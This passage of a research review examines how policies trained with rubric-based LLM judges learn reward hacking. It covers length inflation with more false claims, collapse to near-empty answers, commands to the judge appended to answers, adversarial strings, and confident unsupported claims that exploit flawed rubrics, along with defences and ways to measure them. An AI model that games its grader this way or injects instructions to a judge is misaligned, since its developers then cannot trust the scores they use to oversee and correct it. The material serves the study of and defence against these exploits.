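The answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, and they contained more factual claims and more false ones. To see whether these changes went together, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at eight checkpoints. They subtracted each prompt's average before calculating correlations, because hard questions produce both low rubric scores and many errors, which would otherwise distort the correlations.

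| Correlation with | Presence-based criteria met | Absence-based criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| Number of claims | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of false claims | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.01 | −0.12 |

Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more false claims, but each claim was no more likely to be false. The extra errors seem to come from the answers being longer.

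This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues state. Length, claims and rubric scores all rose during training, so they would correlate even if none of them caused another. To test the mechanism, a developer could train the same policy twice with the same judge and criteria, moving weight from presence criteria to absence criteria in one run. If the mechanism is right, that run should produce shorter answers with fewer false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues list such reweighting and the addition of negative criteria as future work.

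### Are the answers really worse?

In the run that the rubric-free judges marked down, however, the policy's HealthBench score rose by almost half. The policy had not trained on HealthBench's criteria, so its answers apparently contained more of what the doctors who wrote those criteria look for.

But HealthBench is itself a rubric, with 76.1 per cent of its weight on presence and 22.5 per cent on absence, so an answer can gain on it in the same way. On HealthBench questions, the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained answers to the trained ones on 57 per cent of the prompts where both methods gave a clear verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced criteria. That balance can't explain why the rubric-free marks fell less, since neither the policy nor those judges saw the criteria. Length is a more likely reason, because answers grew only 1.7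 times longer on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the other questions.

The rubric-free judges have biases too, and their instructions encourage one towards short answers. They are told to mark padding down under both conciseness and relevance, and to score a response that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. They score factual correctness by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two false claims and a 3 for three or four. An answer with ten claims and one error would therefore score higher on factual correctness than an answer with thirty claims and three errors, even though the same share of claims is false in each. The longer answer's three errors may well do a patient more harm than one would, but its 27 true statements may also be more useful than nine.

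A different judge prompt produced the opposite result for the same starting model. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday questions with human-written rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the answers without a rubric. Its prompt told it to consider depth and level of detail as well as accuracy and relevance, and not to let length influence it. A win counted only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders. The win rate rose from 39.0 per cent before training to 62.2 per cent after.

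The two studies also differ in their questions, rubrics and length of training, so the judge's instructions are only one possible reason for the disagreement. In a further test by Rezaei and colleagues, length appears to matter a great deal. On AlpacaEval, where a model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline system, their policy's win rate rose from 30.0 to 46.4 per cent. The benchmark's length-controlled score, which corrects statistically for judges' preference for long answers, went from 28.2 to 28.0. The correction might also discount some useful detail, but the corrected score gives no sign that the answers improved apart from getting longer.

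Experts could settle much of this by comparing the answers directly. Mahmoud and colleagues used verdicts from experts who had marked other models' answers on individual criteria, without saying which of two answers they preferred. A suitable test would show doctors a question and both answers in random order, without the rubric or any indication of which model wrote each answer. The doctors would choose the answer they would rather a patient or colleague relied on, and mark any dangerous errors. With 100 questions, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 78 per cent preference from an even split.

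If the doctors also preferred the untrained model, the finding would no longer depend on the judges' prompt. If they preferred the trained one, the rubric might be a better guide to quality than the rubric-free marks, at least for medical readers. The result is hard to predict, because the experts who compared research plans for Goel's group preferred the trained policy overall even though they found its plans needlessly complicated. Adding a third version, the trained answer cut by an editor to the length of the untrained one, would show whether the extra text makes the answer worse.

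Until then, the rubric gap counts as measured in training, but the standard it was measured against favours short answers. The growth in length and the imbalance in the rubrics are well established. The answers plausibly became worse for the people who would use them, but this is unconfirmed.

### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

A rubric always omits something, so its author needs to know which omissions do the most damage. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that misranking the best answers matters far more than misranking the rest. Their group, like the other two, includes researchers at Scale AI.

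They analyse an idealised form of training with a KL penalty. The best policy under such a penalty gives each answer its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ the cost of drift, and rescales the result. Suppose that true quality is a percentile between 0 and 1 among the untrained model's answers, and that the proxy shuffles this ranking. Write $q(u)$ for the true percentile of the answer that the proxy places at percentile $u$. The trained policy's average true percentile is then

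$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ grows so quickly that the answers with the highest proxy scores dominate the average. With $\beta=0.1$, the top tenth receives 63 per cent of the trained policy's probability and the bottom half less than 1 per cent. A perfect proxy gives an average percentile of 0.90. If the proxy reverses the order of the worse half, the average is still 0.90 to two decimal places, but if it reverses the better half, the average falls to 0.60. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the policy moves equally far from its starting point in all three cases, so the difference in the averages comes only from which answers the proxy misranks.

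The weight depends on the rank that the proxy assigns, not on the answer's true rank. Placing a bad answer at the top is therefore at least as harmful as misordering two excellent ones. To get the top of the ranking right, a rubric has to keep bad answers out as well as separate good answers from very good ones.

The theorem also assumes that two equally good answers always receive the same proxy score. Rubric gaps violate this assumption, because a rubric may score a padded answer above an equally good short one. The theorem is a sound reason to worry about the top of the ranking, but we can't use it to predict how much harm a particular omission will do.

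To make rubrics better at separating top answers, Zhang and colleagues start with a pool of answers from strong models. They score the pool with the current rubric, take the two highest-scoring answers, and have GPT-4.1 revise the rubric so that it gives them different scores. They then repeat this with the revised rubric. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes and tied at 18 points out of 20. GPT-4.1 added a criterion for urgent imaging, among other changes, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

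The trained model was Qwen3-8B-Base, and GPT-4.1-mini judged its answers during training. The medical results below show the win rate against Qwen3-8B, as judged by GPT-4.1, and the score on HealthBench. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from 16 strong models. The last column shows how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1 on which of two strong answers was better, with ties counted as mistakes.

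| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Correct choice between strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% |
| Revised with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% |
| Revised with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% |
| Revised with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% |
| Revised with four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% |

The gains support the argument, except that in the last two rows, the rubric that produced the better policy was slightly worse at choosing between strong answers. Even the best rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of these pairs, compared with about 70 per cent of pairs from the weaker base model.

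GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that differences in preference between the rubric writer and the judge would not affect the comparison, but a policy could then raise its win rate by catering to GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores are a useful additional check. In a separate experiment with an ordinary reward model, extra training examples raised the win rate from 26.8 to 30.7 per cent while the HealthBench score stayed at about 0.30. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features that appeal to a judge, which is another reason not to rely solely on a judge's verdict made without a rubric.

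In longer runs, Zhang and colleagues observed the pattern the theorem suggests. In both medicine and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly in win rate and benchmark score. Policies trained with repeated rubric revision held their gains much longer but also declined late in training. Zhang and colleagues measured these declines in training, but they didn't separate judge error from rubric gaps. The judge was the same throughout, so the different results came from changing the rubrics. However, some revisions split compound criteria into parts, which may also have made the judge's task easier.

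It is unclear whether such revision would correct the imbalance Mahmoud and colleagues found. The most common change, at 16.7 per cent, was to require something explicit, such as a statement or a justification. Only 6.6 per cent of changes introduced penalties or prohibitions, and these came more often from comparing good answers than from comparing great ones. Great answers seldom contain blatant faults, so comparing them mostly reveals more things to include.

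### Revising the rubric as the policy changes

A rubric written before training can't cover everything the policy will do, so OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, adds criteria at every training step. It samples eight answers from the current policy and eight from a control, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and writes criteria for differences that the rubric misses. Merging duplicates leaves about eight new criteria, and the judge grades the policy's answers on the old and new ones together.

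The justification for the method is that the error in the direction of each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria the rubric leaves out. Adding criteria lowers this bound only if they belong to a correct account of quality. The method uses o3-mini to judge whether they do, and that judgement can be wrong.

The table compares the resulting policies with those trained on the human-written rubrics alone. "One fixed criterion" means that every rubric also includes the universal requirement from RLCF, which penalises off-topic and excessive material. The GPQA-Diamond scores come from policies trained separately on expert science questions.

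| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| With one fixed criterion | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

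The largest gain over fixed rubrics, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when corrected for length. A single fixed criterion achieves most of that gain. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, at most 1.9 points, is no larger than the variation Gunjal's group found between repeated tests on the same benchmark.

The benefits of OnlineRubrics are better documented than the exploits it is supposed to prevent. Rezaei and colleagues warn about self-praise, but they take the example from Huang's group and don't report seeing it in their own runs. They found that 7.7 per cent of the changes to the rubrics concerned gaming and substance over checklists, but this isn't a rate of exploitation, because they had told o3-mini to look for gaming. Their published examples also include criteria against switching language in the middle of an answer. Some answers probably did switch, because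 the instructions required every new criterion to rest on one of the answers compared, but the instructions also mentioned language switching, which weakens this evidence. They therefore report at most one exploit from their own training runs.

The new criteria can also require more content. For a question about making a chemical from glyoxal, Rezaei and colleagues list 13 new criteria with a total weight of 43. One, with a weight of 3, requires a concise answer. By a rough count, nine, with a combined weight of 30, require further material, such as purification steps, cost analysis and advice on scaling up. If this example is typical, revision could strengthen the incentive to write longer answers.

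*DR Tulu* also revises rubrics during training, but gives the rubric-writing model information the policy lacked when it answered. Before training, GPT-4.1 receives search results for each question and writes criteria that remain in use throughout. At each training step, it reads all the sampled answers with their search histories and adds positive criteria for new strengths and negative ones for shared faults. The paper says negative criteria can catch and suppress faults such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look more precise, but does not report how often this occurs. Part of the incentive to copy may also come from outside the rubric, because training includes a separate reward for citations.

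Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's scores on all four of the main benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (scientific literature) | 72.3 | 88.3 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 52.8 | 14.7 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 75.7 | 7.2 |
| DeepResearchBench | 39.0 | 45.4 | 6.4 |

These gains combine the effects of reinforcement learning, the search-based criteria and their revision, so they don't show how much better revised rubrics are than fixed ones. All four benchmarks also use rubrics, so a policy that learned to add material at the expense of accuracy or focus could still score well on them.

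Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric and the policy together could create feedback loops, in which the criteria drift along with the answers. *DR Tulu*'s method for limiting the number of criteria could allow such a loop. After each step, it deletes any added criterion on which all the sampled answers score the same, and keeps those that separate the answers most. It would therefore delete a criterion against copying once every sampled answer copied. The deletion makes no difference at that step, because equal scores don't affect the advantages under GRPO. But if the policy later produced an answer in its own words, the criterion would not be there to reward it unless GPT-4.1 had written it again. This problem is hypothetical, and a developer could check for it by keeping the deleted criteria and grading later answers against them.

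## Attacks shown only on fixed judges

Researchers have also attacked judges directly, without training a policy, by searching for answers that earn undeserved credit. Some researchers could read the judge's internal probabilities, some could read the rubric, and some wrote a message by hand and tested it. A policy in training, by contrast, learns only from its scores. Many of the judges also had no rubric and compared an answer with a known solution, so those results apply to rubric rewards only by analogy.

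### Near-empty and constant answers

The case on the border between a training exploit and a fixed-judge attack arose by accident. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with known answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the question, the policy's answer and the reference answer, and replied yes or no. During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its distance from the starting model rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94 per cent of them with the same stock heading for a reasoning section, with no reasoning after it, and most of the rest with similar openers. The judge marked about 90 per cent of these answers as correct.

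Answers without content have been measured as an exploit in training with rewards based on a reference answer. They came to dominate the policy's output during the run and earned the reward. Rejecting such answers does not require a stronger judge. Zhao and colleagues also plot a run that did not collapse, so collapse was not inevitable.

The evidence grade is lower for rubric rewards. No rubric-rewarded run described so far has shown this exploit, so for ordinary rubrics it is graded "argued only". A reference-answer judge in effect applies a rubric with one criterion, so a single mistaken verdict earns the full reward. Under a rubric with 26 criteria, about the average in the data of Mahmoud and colleagues, an empty answer needs many mistaken verdicts to score well. A long rubric gives less protection if the judge marks all the criteria in one call, because one error could then affect every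 verdict.

After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested ten near-empty answers on twelve judges and five sets of questions. Some of the answers were punctuation marks or a blank space, and others were stock openers in several languages. The test needed access only to the judges' verdicts. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted these answers, in per cent.

| Judge | Average | Worst answer and dataset |
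|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier, trained to check answers | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Master-RM-7B, trained to resist this attack | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The largest Qwen judge was far easier to fool than the 7-billion-parameter one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. In support of this, they found that hiding the question from Qwen2.5-72B cut its error rate from 87.6 per cent to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on broader reasoning questions. A rubric judge could similarly credit a criterion because the fact in it is true, even if the answer doesn't state it. Yu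 and colleagues hid the image from their model to prevent a similar mistake.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts was an unreliable defence, since it lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9 per cent but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4 per cent. Training the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 answers to their first sentence, labelled them as incorrect, and added them to the training data for their Master-RM judges.

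Some newer judges still fail. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tried the same ten answers on Qwen3-30B, and at least one fooled it on 79 to 98 per cent of questions, depending on the dataset. Neither group tested a frontier model released in 2026.

Constant answers, which ignore the prompt, have a longer history. Zhao and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models that produced nonsense scored highly on several benchmarks marked by judges. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested constant answers against a rubric by replacing students' answers with a fixed text, which was either nearly empty, a persuasive message or an imitation of the grader's own format. The judge rejected more than 90 per cent of the answers in each group. This is encouraging for rubrics, but the test covered only one grading set-up, and a constant answer that succeeded even one time in ten would still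 earn undeserved credit.

In rubric-rewarded training, a collapse to near-empty answers would be hard to overlook, because developers routinely record answer length. Answers grew in all four main runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, and in the small *Autorubric* run they became shorter but stayed far from empty, so we can rule out such a collapse in those runs with some confidence. Constant answers have a closer counterpart in the placeholder lists that the science policy in *Rubric Dropout* wrote late in training. Such a template is long and may still mention the topic, but it serves much the same purpose as a constant answer.

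### Instructions addressed to the judge

An answer can also contain a message telling the judge what mark to give. *"Important You should give me full credits!"* (2026) describes five versions, all written by hand and added to the end of a student's answer. One claims that the rubric has changed, another redefines the correct answer, and a third replaces the question with an easy one. The fourth orders the judge to give full marks, and the fifth casts the judge as a lenient teacher.

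*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) measures the effect of one such command on essays marked out of 27. The command raised scores by 6.43 points on average, nearly a quarter of the scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. The attack needed no access to the judge's internals, but the grading prompt was simple and had no protection. The researchers note that a prompt can tell the judge to ignore commands inside the essay.

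The persuasive messages in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* included commands of this kind, and they mostly failed. The judge in that test saw only the message, whereas in the essay test the command was added to an essay, so the judge had real work to credit. A policy's answers would more plausibly resemble the essays with added commands. Yu and colleagues' specially trained judges also gave some undeserved credit to answers written to attack them.

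The closest behaviour in a rubric-rewarded run is the claim of compliance, which Wang, Shi and colleagues measured and He and colleagues reported. Such a claim is a statement that the answer is complete and contains no command to the judge. No run described so far produced a command. The phrase search by Wang, Shi and colleagues would have caught commands that mention the rubric, but it covered only their own runs. Few developers publish their policies' answers, so commands may have appeared in training without outsiders knowing.

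### Strings found by automated search

Researchers can use a program to search for text that changes the verdict, instead of writing an attack by hand. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on judges that pick the best of several answers. The attacker controls only one answer, so the program generates rival answers and searches for text that beats them. Another attack inserts emojis into words, which breaks them into unusual tokens and makes a safety judge less likely to recognise harmful content. Under a rubric, the equivalent would be an answer that hides a fault from the judge and so keeps the credit for avoiding that fault.

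Many such searches produce gibberish that no policy would write. Li and colleagues limited their search to more probable text. They asked a judge model to continue a solution, kept the most probable continuations of one to seven tokens, and tested which ones changed a verdict from "no" to "yes". This method requires access to the model's probabilities. The judges compared answers with a reference and did not use a rubric.

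In 22 of 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four datasets, more than 90 per cent of questions had at least one string in the collection that worked. Such figures depend heavily on the size of the collection, which was 936 strings for one combination. If each of those strings worked independently on 1 per cent of questions, 99.99 per cent of questions would have at least one that worked. The median success rate of a single string, 30.3 per cent, better indicates what a policy would gain by settling on one.

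Those rates also apply only when the string replaces the entire answer. When Li and colleagues added the strings to a wrong solution instead, the average success rate was 58.1 per cent against Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, and 27.5 per cent against Llama-3.2-3B. It was at most 23 per cent against the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero against two judges trained for reference-based rewards.

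A search for attacks can also return false positives. When the search was run directly on Omni-Judge, it returned 526 strings, but 491 contained the correct answer, so the judge was right to accept them. Each of the other 35 worked on only one question. Omni-Judge was also vulnerable to strings found on other models, mostly because of special formatting tokens and similar artefacts. Filtering these out cut the success rate from 30.4 to 1.4 per cent. The same filter only reduced the rate on Qwen3-30B from 98.3 to 94.5 per cent, because ordinary words also worked.

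Li and colleagues then trained policies with GRPO without showing them any of the strings. With an unprotected Qwen3-30B judge, false credit came to dominate in 5 of 10 runs on one mathematics dataset and in 3 of 10 on another. After they trained the judge to reject the strings, this happened in none of 20 runs. The repeated runs show that whether the same set-up collapses can depend on the random seed. These results were measured during training, but the rewards were again based on a reference answer.

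No matching exploit has appeared in the rubric-rewarded runs described so far, but one would have been hard to identify with the searches used. The reference judges of Mahmoud and colleagues would probably have rejected credit earned with a strange string, but the exploit might not have stood out within the study's broad error categories.

### Confident tone, cited sources and length

Judges can also respond to how an answer sounds. To isolate this effect, an attack must keep the content the same. According to *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Xianglin Yang and colleagues designed an attack in 2026 that manipulates style while preserving meaning. But if a rubric explicitly gives credit for a confident style, a judge can reward it without error.

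Qin and colleagues tested such a rubric on questions that press for a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. Each question comes with a few documents, and an honest answer has to say that they leave the matter open or contradict each other. A *certificate* for each question lists the claims that the evidence permits and those it rules out. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scores this answer and a prewritten honest one. The attacking answer counts as an exploit if it scores at least as high as the honest one and Opus 5, acting as the checker, finds that it violates the certificate.

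The generic rubric rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging. The attack succeeded on 64 per cent of 45 difficult questions. Because the rubric itself rewarded confidence where it was not warranted, this result is evidence of a gap in the rubric, but little evidence of whether judges prefer a confident tone when the rubric does not reward it.

The length increases that Mahmoud and colleagues measured during rubric training are better evidence about length than anything in these attacks. The only evidence on citations is the mention of copied text in *DR Tulu*, which gives no rate. None of the runs described so far included a measurement of confident tone, so whether it grew is unknown.

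### Answers written to fit a flawed rubric

Qin and colleagues mainly set out to test rubrics that language models write. One question requires the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The packet reports no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence on hospital patients, so it doesn't support any exact probability. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model still gave 20 of its 100 points for the answer "0.0%", as if the lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. The attacking answer gave that figure and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

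Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 questions, without any hint that the questions had no supportable answer. The table gives the share of rubrics exploited for most of these models. The 45 difficult questions are those on which rubrics from at least two of three earlier models had failed, so the last column is a poor guide to typical questions.

| Source of the rubric | 150 questions | 45 difficult questions |
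|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Generic rubric for decisive answers | – | 64% |
| Rubric made from the certificate | – | 0% |

Seven of the eleven models did no better on the difficult questions than the generic rubric. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can guide the attacker by stating the claim that the evidence rules out. The zero in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the checker applied the same certificate that the rubric was made from, so the two were bound to agree on most answers.

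Judge errors rarely caused the exploits. When Qin and colleagues had two larger Claude models rescore 60 of the attacker's answers, no final verdict changed, although only 10 of those answers violated the certificate. Across all their experiments with surviving records, 514 of the attacker's 522 answers that violated the certificate scored at least as high as the honest answer. The exploit rate is therefore almost the same as the share of rubrics that led the attacker to make an unsupported claim. When a rubric rewarded honesty, the attacker usually wrote an honest answer because that was how to score well.

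The absolute rates are much less certain than the table implies. In one test, Qin and colleagues kept the rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the model that checked answers against the certificates. The attacks succeeded on 33 per cent of the difficult questions with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 67 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the researchers had agreed with Opus 5 on 38 of 40 answers in an earlier blind check, but an audit later found errors in some certificates and honest answers, so it is unclear which checker is most accurate. Luck also affects whether a rubric holds. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each difficult question, 27 of the 45 questions had some rubrics that failed and some that held.

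An extra sentence asking for rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate on the difficult questions from 67 to 49 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 36 to 22 per cent for Opus 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and only without correcting for the testing of three models.

In all of these attacks, the model reads the rubric and is told to ignore honesty. Qin and colleagues also ran a small test without an attacker, which is closer to training. For 18 of the difficult questions, a Claude Sonnet model wrote five ordinary answers to each without seeing the rubric, and the judge picked the one with the highest score. On 13 questions, at least one of the five answers was honest, and the judge picked an honest one every time. On the other five questions, every answer violated the certificate. Choosing by rubric gave a dishonest answer 28 per cent of the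 time, compared with 44 per cent for a random choice.

These rubrics therefore did more good than harm when the policy sometimes answered honestly. But when all the sampled answers are dishonest, GRPO would reinforce the highest-scoring ones. Qin and colleagues did not train a policy, and none of the training studies described above tested whether policies learn to make unsupported claims on unanswerable questions. The closest finding comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, whose policy made more false claims as its answers grew longer.

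### Repairing rubrics before training

If a model can find holes in a rubric, a developer can use it to close them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this before training starts. The method begins with a rubric written directly from the prompt. One model then writes an answer that should pass every criterion but still fail the task. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only the name of the city, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks.

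The attack counts only if the training judge gives the bad answer full marks and another model, which is not shown the rubric, confirms that the fault is real and serious. A third model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria remain. The cycle stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no accepted change. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite filled all the other roles.

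Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The original rubrics scored the better answer higher 70.1 per cent of the time, and the repaired ones 77.1 per cent. Rubrics refined by the method of Zhang and colleagues in *Chasing the Tail* reached 74.0 per cent. The repaired rubrics' accuracy dropped to 71.7 per cent when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers in full, and to 72.8 per cent when it wrote answers without deliberate faults. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer than the originals, averaging 4.66 criteria instead of 4.36 on one benchmark.

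Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 real user queries, once with each kind of rubric. The policies trained on repaired rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The table shows two of the tests. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length. The HealthBench-Hard scores use a separate scoring rule, so they aren't comparable with other HealthBench results.

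| Policy and test | Untrained | Original rubrics | Best of three other methods | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval | 15.62 | 18.18 | 22.84 | 24.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 28.93 | 30.24 | 32.38 | 33.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 39.95 | 41.73 | 42.15 | 42.43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HealthBench-Hard | 25.19 | 25.41 | 26.60 | 27.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.91 | 29.60 | 30.75 | 32.20 |
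| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 35.28 | 36.02 | 37.17 | 37.94 |

The lead over the best alternative is between 0.3 and 1.5 points, and the results have no error bars. GPT-4.1 scored all the tests, which may favour policies trained under a smaller model from the same family, though every method shared that advantage. The repaired rubrics lost only two comparisons, both by less than half a point and both for Qwen2.5-7B on scores not corrected for length or style. The policy trained on *Chasing the Tail* rubrics may have scored higher there because its answers were longer or more heavily formatted.

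The repaired rubrics may have improved results simply by describing good answers more accurately, so the improvement doesn't show that the repairs prevented an exploit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call their own evidence on reward hacking indirect. A more direct test would use the bad answers that the method already stores. A developer could train one policy on the original rubrics and another on the repaired ones, then count how often each policy's answers contain the faults that the attacking model predicted. If those faults became more common only under the original rubrics, the attacking model would have correctly predicted what the policy learned to exploit.

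## Which weaknesses training finds, and how fast

Most inputs that fool a fixed judge will never matter in training. A weakness becomes an exploit only if the policy happens to produce answers that trigger it, the judge scores those answers above the others in their group, and the policy can repeat the behaviour on other prompts.

### Slow discovery, fast uptake

A run with 96 prompts per step and 16 answers to each produces 1,536 answers per step. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million per answer appears about once in 650 steps, which is slightly longer than a whole run in *Rubric Dropout*. At one in a billion, it appears about once in 650,000 steps. An automated search can find strings that are rarer still. If the policy gives each token of a ten-token string a probability of one in a hundred, the whole string has a probability of one in $10^{20}$.

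Once the behaviour appears, the push can be strong. Suppose that one answer in a group of 16 earns a bonus $\delta$ and the other 15 have equal scores. The group's average rises by $\delta/16$ and its standard deviation is $\delta\sqrt{15}/16$, so the advantage of the lucky answer is

$$A=\frac{\delta-\delta/16}{\delta\sqrt{15}/16}=\sqrt{15}\approx 3.9.$$

When answers' scores are otherwise tied, the size of the bonus cancels out, so a tiny bonus raises an answer's advantage as much as a large one. But rubric scores seldom tie. If the scores without the bonus have a standard deviation of 0.1, a bonus of 0.04, about the value of one criterion in 26, raises an answer's advantage by slightly less than 0.4 on average. A better answer without the behaviour can easily score higher.

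One appearance is also rarely enough for a model to learn a behaviour. If an update doubles the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour, the next appearance is still, on average, more than 300 steps away. The model learns the behaviour quickly only when it appears often enough for each update to build on the last.

Some weaknesses are present before training starts, so the policy does not have to discover them. At the error rate Mahmoud and colleagues measured on an untrained policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini would wrongly give credit more than 4,000 times in a step of 1,536 answers. Training only has to favour the answers that receive more of this credit.

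### Frequency multiplied by acceptance

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this reasoning in mathematics, using judges that compare an answer with a known solution. They took 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer from earlier attacks on fixed judges. For each kind, they multiplied the probability that the starting policy writes it by the probability that the judge accepts it. They then multiplied the result by the number of answers per step (256) to get the *exposure*, which is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step at the start of training.

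The starting policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers. They made up 19 of 174,760 samples, and no exploit took hold in 300 steps of training. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in the data for an earlier round of fine-tuning, each at 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples.

An exploit then took hold in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns, one more frequent and the other more acceptable to the judge, and exposure correctly predicted which one took hold in all six.

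No pattern in the main runs took hold with an exposure below 1.92, or about one rewarded answer in every 133. The patterns that did take hold had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by the time they counted as exploits. A pattern with a constant probability of one in a million would need about 150,000 steps of the imagined run to appear 234 times. Reinforcement reduces the number of steps by making the behaviour more common, but only after it has begun to recur. Every run used 256 answers per step, so it is unclear whether the threshold depends on the number of rewarded answers or on their share.

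The policy learned to exploit the vulnerable judges only on hard questions. Early in training, these judges accepted 19 to 23 per cent of answers to hard questions, so an accepted exploit received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy questions they accepted 61 to 67 per cent, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. By analogy, training with a rubric should reinforce false credit most strongly on criteria that the policy seldom meets, though Lyu and colleagues did not test rubrics.

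Exposure predicts only which exploit takes hold first. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often replaced it later. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploit by rule in two runs, another took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had.

These results come from one small policy, and in the main runs the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. A policy can also find such an exploit when nobody has planted it, as the one that Zhao and colleagues trained did when it collapsed into stock headings.

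### What changes the odds

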